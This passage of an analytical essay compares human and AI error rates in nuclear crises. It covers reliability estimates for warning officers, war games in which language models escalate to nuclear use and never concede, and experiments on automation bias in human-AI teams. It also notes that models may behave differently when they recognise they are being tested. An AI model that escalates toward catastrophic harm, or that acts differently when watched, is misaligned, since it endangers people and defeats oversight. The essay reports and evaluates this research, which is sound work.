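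Another version, set out in a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, assigns teams a level of dependence instead of assuming that colleagues err independently. Three independent officers who each accept a given false alarm 10% of the time would all accept it one time in a thousand. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, once one officer has erred, the probability that the next one also errs is (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%. All three then accept the alarm about 3% of the time, 30 times as often. This is the same problem as common-cause failure in machines, with a shared display or a confident senior officer as the common cause.

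Swain and Guttmann's standard estimate is that a reactor crew has a 10% chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within ten minutes, 1% within 20 minutes and 0.1% within 30. If the ten-minute rate applied to NORAD, about 100 of its 999 alarms would have gone unresolved. Officers sent only six to a threat assessment conference, and not all of those because they were puzzled. Either warning officers are much quicker than reactor crews or, more likely, most of their alarms were much easier to diagnose. Using one industry's error rate in another can therefore be misleading.

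Researchers have tested these methods against real errors, with mixed results. In the 1990s the British specialist Barry Kirwan gave 30 assessors a set of 30 tasks whose true error rates he knew but they did not. The assessors used three methods, including HEART and the one in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since errors can be anywhere from very rare to more likely than not, this is clearly better than guessing, and it is accurate enough to find the weak points in a procedure.

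In a later international study, fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, and teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. The teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes teams that used the same method disagreed substantially.

With this much uncertainty, if the estimate is that officers wrongly accept 1% of difficult alarms, the true rate could easily be 0.1% or 10%. A program with a measured rate of 0.5% on the same alarms might be five times worse than the officers or 20 times better. Researchers also tested the method mostly on industrial tasks and reactor emergencies, where they could count the errors, and they have no such count for leaders deciding whether to launch.

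## War games with AI players, with and without human players

Nobody has data on how often leaders would use nuclear weapons in a severe crisis, so researchers study the decision in war games. Players take the roles of officials in an invented crisis and choose what their side does next. In recent years, some players have been large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models' use of nuclear weapons in these games has led to alarming headlines. To judge whether the models are more dangerous than people, we need to know what people do in comparable games.

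### One crisis, two kinds of players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models have long since been superseded, so the study is now more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current AI.

The game takes place near Taiwan and has two moves. In the first, Chinese militia boats harass an American aircraft carrier group, and the team advises the president on when the ships may fire and how far to rely on a new AI-controlled defence system. In the second, that system has killed Chinese fishermen by mistake, and the team recommends a response. The two moves offer 21 actions, from diplomacy to invasion, but no nuclear ones.

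Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 simulated games for each model and compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each action. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if half the human teams chose an action, the simulated teams could choose it up to about 18 percentage points more or less often and still count as a match.

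The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways but not in others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often to let the AI system pick targets, with a human deciding whether to fire. But all three models also chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. In the second move, all three chose to increase weapons production more often than the experts, GPT-3.5 chose more often to call up reservists, and GPT-4o chose clandestine operations more often. After a de-escalatory choice in the first move, human teams made an aggressive one in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

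Lamparth and colleagues also calculated an overall aggressiveness score, the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, adjusted for the total. They admit that the classification is subjective. For example, it counts gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive. On this score, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they chose without discussion. When they first wrote out a discussion among the team members, they became more aggressive and came closer to the experts. Only GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the experts. The results are therefore mixed, though later writers often cite the study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts.

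The instructions also affect how to interpret the comparison. Lamparth and colleagues told each model to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible, so when a model's choices differed from the experts', it may have predicted human behaviour badly rather than shown a preference of its own. The models were poor at simulating people. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices, and the simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another.

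Small changes to the briefing could have large effects, however. GPT-3.5 became about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's priorities: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, in that order.

### Twenty-one games without people

The study behind most of the recent headlines, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had no human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

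On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne assigned each option a number but gave the models only verbal descriptions. Limited nuclear use, a tactical strike on a military target, was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

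Each model filled 14 of the 42 places in these games. The table shows how many times it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

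At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. Most of the coverage used that percentage, but it probably somewhat overstates nuclear use. Two of the options above 450 are threats to destroy cities, not strikes, so a model that jumped straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne reports three cases in the tournament in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

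The gaps between the models are also uncertain. If Claude and GPT-5.2 were equally likely to reach 450, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 against 9, or a larger one, more than a third of the time.

As with the NORAD alarms, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. The models made about 650 choices. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. The same tournament can therefore have a rate of 95% per game and at most 11% per choice. For nuclear weapons, the rate per game is arguably more relevant, since one use is enough for a catastrophe, but that rate rises with the number of turns.

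The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, about 7% of choices. A losing model might fight less hard, but it never made a concession. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the study, because ending a real crisis often requires one side to concede something.

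### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 on one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 on all eight sides it played and won six games. In one game, it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits and chose a tactical nuclear strike, explaining that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

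If the deadline alone caused this change, then results from a safety test without time pressure could be a poor guide to how a model would act during a nuclear alarm, when a president might have ten minutes or less. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, both leaders read in their briefing that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime and prison or execution for its leaders. Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Giving the same model the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

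Claude's average level of escalation hardly changed between the games without a deadline and the games with one, while GPT-5.2's more than doubled. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another.

### Accidents that only made things worse

Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war. In one, the game about an imminent enemy attack, Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the game's rules turned that action into all-out war.

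Payne had added random accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or any higher step on the escalation ladder, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that an accident would move its action up one to three steps. The chance was greater if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident moved it up one step to all-out war. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, and an accident moved it up three steps.

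No accident moved an action down the ladder, though real orders can also fail in that direction, for example when a message doesn't get through or a weapon doesn't work. Accidents were also common. A model that makes ten nuclear-level choices, each with a 10% risk of an accident, has a 65% chance of at least one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. Payne's figures for all-out war include the effects of these accidents, so the figures for tactical use probably do too.

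The rule also makes it hard to compare the models. Payne writes that Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, whereas Gemini and GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that level. But GPT-5.2 never chose it either. In at least nine games, Claude made strategic nuclear threats, which are two steps below all-out war. If the chance of an accident was 10%, and jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely, each threat had nearly a 7% chance of turning into all-out war. The chance of avoiding that in all nine games would be about 54%. Claude could therefore have avoided all-out war by luck, as some historians think humans have. A fairer comparison would score the risks each player took as well as the outcomes.

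These accidents also differed from the real near misses. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, faulty data affected what people believed, and they had at least a few minutes to check it before anyone acted. In Payne's game, an accident changes what a state does, so the strike has already happened by the time the state's leader learns of the error. The rule therefore leaves out the checks by telephone and second sensor that make up much of the human baseline.

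Payne found that the models never told their opponents when an escalation was accidental, although they could have, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This would be dangerous in a real crisis. Payne compares it to the human bias of explaining other people's actions by their character and not their circumstances. But the opponents may have judged that an escalation was more likely to be deliberate than accidental. When Claude chose actions in the middle of the ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Even if accidents explained 10 of those 70 percentage points, an opponent who assumed that the escalation was deliberate would have been right six times out of seven.

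### Where the escalation comes from

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game outright. Both leaders were warned in their briefings that they would lose their allies or invite new challengers if they backed down. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. A player who cared only about winning, whether a person or a model, would therefore have had little reason to make concessions.

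In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation depends more on the game's objectives than on the models' dispositions. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players who could set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

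Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, but they express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats but not the doubts. Payne also hypothesizes that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until the prospect of certain defeat overcame the restraint, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

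A larger study of single decisions suggests that the models' training isn't the whole explanation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. They put real countries in the decision-maker's role in 76 crisis scenarios, and each model answered every version five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Yet GPT-5.2, with the same training, reached 450 in 64% of its places in Payne's tournament.

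Part of this gap is due to the number of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28% of games. That is well short of 64%, so something else in Payne's games, such as the scoring, the stories or an opponent who hits back, must have made escalation more likely. The training texts could still explain why the models reacted to such pressure with strikes and never with concessions.

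Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. All five answers to a question matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use about 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of these differences may reflect the countries' real policies, but a model's overall "rate of nuclear use" still depends on which countries and wordings the researchers picked.

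Presenting a decision as part of a game can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest in which only one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which would make games even less reliable as a guide to its behaviour in real use.

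### How often human players use nuclear weapons

Human players use nuclear weapons in war games too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times. The players came from the American national security community, with people from the intelligence agencies playing China. *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Fang, 2024) reports that eight games ended in nuclear use. This fits the team's own account in the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, which mentions seven China teams that used nuclear weapons. With so few games, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

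In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham report that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing and the defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. This resembles GPT-5.2's behavior when it faced certain defeat at a deadline. Escalating to avoid defeat is clearly not peculiar to machines, though the resemblance doesn't show that people and models reason alike.

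The team wanted to learn what might lead commanders to use nuclear weapons and what would happen next, so it started the game with a war already under way. The Taipei Times (2024) noted that the game was not designed to measure how likely nuclear use would be in reality.

In other games, people have been more restrained. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972, many with senior officials as players. The records include discussions after the games, in which players explained why they had not used nuclear weapons. They cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine, and their country's reputation in eight. In one game, the designers had made small nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as they could, but the players still didn't see how using them would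 deter further attacks.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable and points out that many of the scenarios are described in only a few words. A game about a "Poland crisis" might have put the players under great pressure to use nuclear weapons, which would make their restraint impressive. It might instead have resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, when NATO had no plans to fight, and restraint would then be unremarkable.

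Officials raised ethical reasons in only three of Pauly's 26 games. They spoke mainly about retaliation and usefulness but still held back, so a calculating tone doesn't show that a player, human or artificial, will use nuclear weapons. Payne notes that Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools, without horror, and suggests that models lack the moral taboo that has restrained people since 1945. Pauly's records cast doubt on that argument, because the officials seldom talked about morality either.

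The choice of people also matters. Ludvik highlights Pauly's finding that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, designed some of the first political and military war games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while its social scientists showed restraint. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Emery's history for the finding that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Those early computers followed rules that people had written, so this finding is evidence more about a way of modelling war than about language models.

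People, like models, may make nuclear threats far more readily than they carry them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two exercises in which both teams playing China made early nuclear threats, hoping to keep the United States out of the war. Neither side thought early nuclear use was necessary.

### Which rates can be compared

The table puts the main figures side by side. No two rows measure quite the same thing.

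| Source | Who decided | Unit | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Three models | Game | 20 of 21, possibly including some threats |
| Payne | Three models | Player in a game | 32 of 42, possibly including some threats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | Single answer | Under 2% for every model |
| Fang, on the CSIS game | Teams of experts | Game | 8 of 15 |
| History since 1945 | Governments | Crisis | 0, out of a disputed number |

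Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards. They are, but the experts in the Taiwan game also used nuclear weapons in more than half of their games. The gap between the models' 95% and the historical zero doesn't prove that models are too dangerous to advise a president, because the same reasoning would disqualify much of Washington's national security community on the basis of the experts' 53%. A more plausible explanation for both rates is that games produce far more nuclear use than reality does, whoever is playing.

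One reason is that nobody dies in a game, and neither human players nor models suffer for ordering a nuclear strike. League and Dawson add that games push players to act, whereas real leaders can often wait. Games also start in the middle of a severe crisis, but most years since 1945 had no such crisis.

The historical record of no nuclear use in crises is also a weaker standard than it seems. If only three crises since 1945 were as severe as the ones in Payne's games, the formula used for the NORAD log rules out only a rate of nuclear use above 63% per crisis. Using the 13 cases in the Chatham House report lowers that limit to 21%, but few of those cases were as severe as a game in which each leader is told that the enemy will launch within hours. Payne similarly suggests that people may have avoided nuclear use only because they never faced enough pressure.

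Payne's conclusions are more careful than the coverage suggested. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Payne mainly claims that models differ from one another, that the same model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, and that researchers need to check how closely models resemble people before using them to simulate crises. The tournament supports the second claim well, at least for GPT-5.2. Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This also means such games can't show that people would have done better.

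Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the rules stay the same. League and Dawson's AI players used nuclear weapons after one side received a goal. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike made GPT-5.2 about four percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Such results show what makes a model more dangerous, even without a human baseline. To find out whether a model is more dangerous than people, researchers have to have people play the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their questions, and League and Dawson call for tests of AI players against human play.

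Even in a matched study, the human and AI samples would differ in kind. Forty-eight human teams are different groups of people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, while 80 games by one model are more like 80 games by the same team. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so repeating the game measures that model more precisely but doesn't correct the biases. If a model makes a mistake that only one human team in 48 would make, the mistake could recur in every office that uses the model.

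The number of games needed depends on the size of the difference between people and the model. Suppose that human teams playing Payne's game would use nuclear weapons half the time. If a model's true rate were 86%, about 23 games played by people and 23 by the model would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If its true rate were 64%, they would need about 190 of each. The CSIS team ran 15 games with experts. A study of that size could detect a model that uses nuclear weapons far more often than people do, but would probably miss one that uses them only somewhat more often.

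## Experiments on people who are advised by a machine

Most proposals for AI in nuclear command keep a person involved in the decision. Tests of people alone or of models alone can't show how often a person advised by a model would make mistakes, because advice changes how people judge the evidence.

People advised by a machine can trust it when it is wrong or reject its advice when it is right. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to the failure of an automated identification system and the established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. Psychologists call the opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine, algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What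 is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it.

### Petrov's problem as a survey

An undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*, put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. They had a minute and 45 seconds per crisis to look at 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

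One group had only the indicators. The other two also received a risk assessment based on the same indicators, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated the assessments. One of these two groups received reasonable assessments in all four practice crises, while the other received an absurdly high risk estimate in one of them. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

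The launch rate was 31.4% among people whose AI had been reliable, 8.8% among those without an AI, and 9.1% among those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the reliable AI led roughly eight people to launch who otherwise wouldn't have. With groups this small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

The experiment can't supply a realistic error rate for officers. About two thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, their choices had no real consequences, and even without an AI, about one in 11 chose to launch on weak evidence. The experiment is better evidence that trust in a machine can change people's decisions. Tao notes that the effect might be smaller in a real crisis, for reasons such as greater vigilance, or larger, for reasons such as stress and years of good experience with the system.

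Tao's experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have followed any confident expert. This omission matters for explaining the result, but it matters less for deciding whether to install the AI, because a mistaken launch is equally bad whatever led people to it.

### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

Horowitz and Kahn did include human advisers, in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

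In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. It was correct or incorrect at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed the well-trained human analyst most often, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much.

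But switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The advisers were also wrong about half the time, however well trained they were supposed to be, so although the experiment shows when people follow advice, it can't measure how much a good machine would help them.

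### Cadets and soldiers

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could reveal the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

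This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians took part in 2022, when most people had less experience with AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But their count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and they report 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45% would greatly overstate algorithm aversion.

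In another experiment, AI advice seemed to have no effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 Australian officer cadets watch film clips as if operating a remote gun. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect. Neither kind significantly changed how often the cadets decided correctly, although an experiment with 81 participants could have missed a moderate effect.

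The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. Officers in a warning centre have only instrument readings, so they may find it harder to ignore a machine's interpretation.

The largest of the military experiments is *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky (2026),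 in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, warns against reading too much into a single study.

That caution is justified, because the experiment measured which source soldiers trusted more, not whether their trust was warranted. Someone can trust an AI less than a colleague and still trust both too much. The approval rates also can't be converted into error rates, because approving a strike is not in itself an error.

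None of these participants were senior officers advising on nuclear use. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to that role. The survey examined what shapes their trust in AI, not how often it leads them into error.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which strategic analysts, former military advisers and others took part in a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants tended to trust the AI when it confirmed what they already thought and to dismiss it when it didn't. The workshop recorded these observations but did not measure error rates. Still, if real advisers behaved this way, the AI would make them more confident without correcting many of their mistakes.

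### When the pair does worse than the AI

The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

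People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

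If that is right, people may become less useful as a check as AI improves. An officer who can catch a mediocre program's errors may only add errors to the output of an excellent one. It is unclear which case would apply to nuclear warning, because nobody has measured how well officers recognise real attacks.

The overall loss was less clear in the newer experiments, since the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But the same team's update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine tenths of them can't show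 whether the person improved or worsened the AI's performance.

### The three arms of a fair trial

A fair trial needs to test three conditions on the same alarms: people with their current tools, people with those tools and the AI, and the AI alone. People with their current tools are the counterfactual baseline, so comparing the first two conditions shows what adding the AI would do. Comparing the last two shows whether the person improves on the AI. A trial that only compared the AI with people working without it would leave out people working with the AI, which is the arrangement most states say they want.

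Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that in AI research generally, tests of AI alone measure something different from tests of people working with AI. Since tests with real participants are slow and expensive, they would use cheap tests of the AI alone for screening and keep tests with participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

An invented example shows why all three arms are necessary. Suppose a trial uses 1,000 simulated alarms, some false and some from real attacks. Officers with their current tools misjudge 100 of them, and the AI alone misjudges 40. When they work together, the officer makes the final decision. If both misjudge an alarm in the same way, the error goes through, because there is no disagreement to alert the officer. Let *B* be the number of alarms that both misjudge, *P* the number that only the officer would misjudge and *M*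 the number that only the AI misjudges. If the officer overrules a share *o* of the AI's correct advice and follows a share *f* of its wrong advice whenever they disagree, then

errors by the pair = *B* + *oP* + *fM*.

| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors | Good advice often overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (*B*) | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the officer wrong (*P*) | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Only the AI wrong (*M*) | 30 | 10 | 30 |
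| Correct advice overruled (*o*) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong advice followed (*f*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors by officers with current tools | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Errors by the pair** | **34** | **46** | **61** |

In the middle column, the officers are as good at handling disagreements as in the first, but they and the AI tend to misjudge the same alarms, so the officers have few chances to correct it. In the last column, they have plenty of chances but overrule the AI too often when it is right. The pair beats the AI only if

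*oP* < (1 − *f*)*M*,

which means that the officers must correct more errors than they introduce. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which derives formal limits on what such teams can achieve, also includes a term for how strongly the errors of person and machine are correlated.

Without the AI-alone arm, all three columns would count as successes, because the pair always makes far fewer errors than the officers did before. The result would be 40 errors against 100 in every column if the trial left out the pair, so the differences between the columns would not show.

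Even so, the arm with the fewest errors may not be the safest. Suppose the 90 alarms in the last column that only the officers misjudge are real attacks, and the 30 that only the AI misjudges are false alarms. Leaving aside the ten shared errors, the AI alone would accept 30 false alarms as real and miss no attacks, while the pair would accept six false alarms and miss 45 attacks. If starting a war by mistake is 99 times as bad as failing to respond to an attack, the pair is much safer, even though it makes more errors. Researchers therefore have to report false alarms and missed attacks separately for each arm.

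The arms should also include the colleagues, second sensors and telephone calls available in practice. Almost all the experiments above tested people working alone, so they can't show whether colleagues would catch an officer's mistake or be misled by the same advice.

### Training and interface design

In Tao's experiment, seeing the AI fail once during practice brought the launch rate back to about what it was without an AI. This would be a simple remedy if it worked on real crews. But participants had seen the AI fail in one of only four practice crises, so they had good reason to distrust it. The test also contained only an unsupported warning, so we can't tell whether participants had become better at recognising errors or had only raised their threshold for believing any warning, and would have rejected a correct one too.

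A reliable AI gives its users little practice in catching its mistakes. If NORAD evaluated alarms at its 1983 rate, a program that misjudged one in 1,000 would make about one mistake every four years, and many officers would never see one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Crews would therefore need to practice on simulated failures. These should run on equipment kept separate from the live screens, because simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live screens in November 1979. The failures would have to be frequent enough for crews to learn from them, but not so frequent that crews learned to ignore the machine.

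The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the studies also differed in other ways. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made soldiers as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify that trust.

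Showing people an AI's confidence may help if the AI is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants received advice from AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely the person and AI together were to outperform either one alone. The 1960 warning that mistook the moon for a missile attack would have failed badly by this standard, because it was nearly certain and wrong.

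People also need a way to express doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A warning officer who doesn't know has a reason to call another radar site. An interface that let the officer only accept or reject the AI's assessment could discourage that call.

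When people receive the advice may also matter. Tao's participants had the AI's assessment while deciding, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's had to answer before receiving any advice. Answering first preserves an independent judgement and makes disagreements visible, but it takes time, which is scarce if a missile may be minutes away. The two experiments differ too much in other ways to show how much answering first helps.

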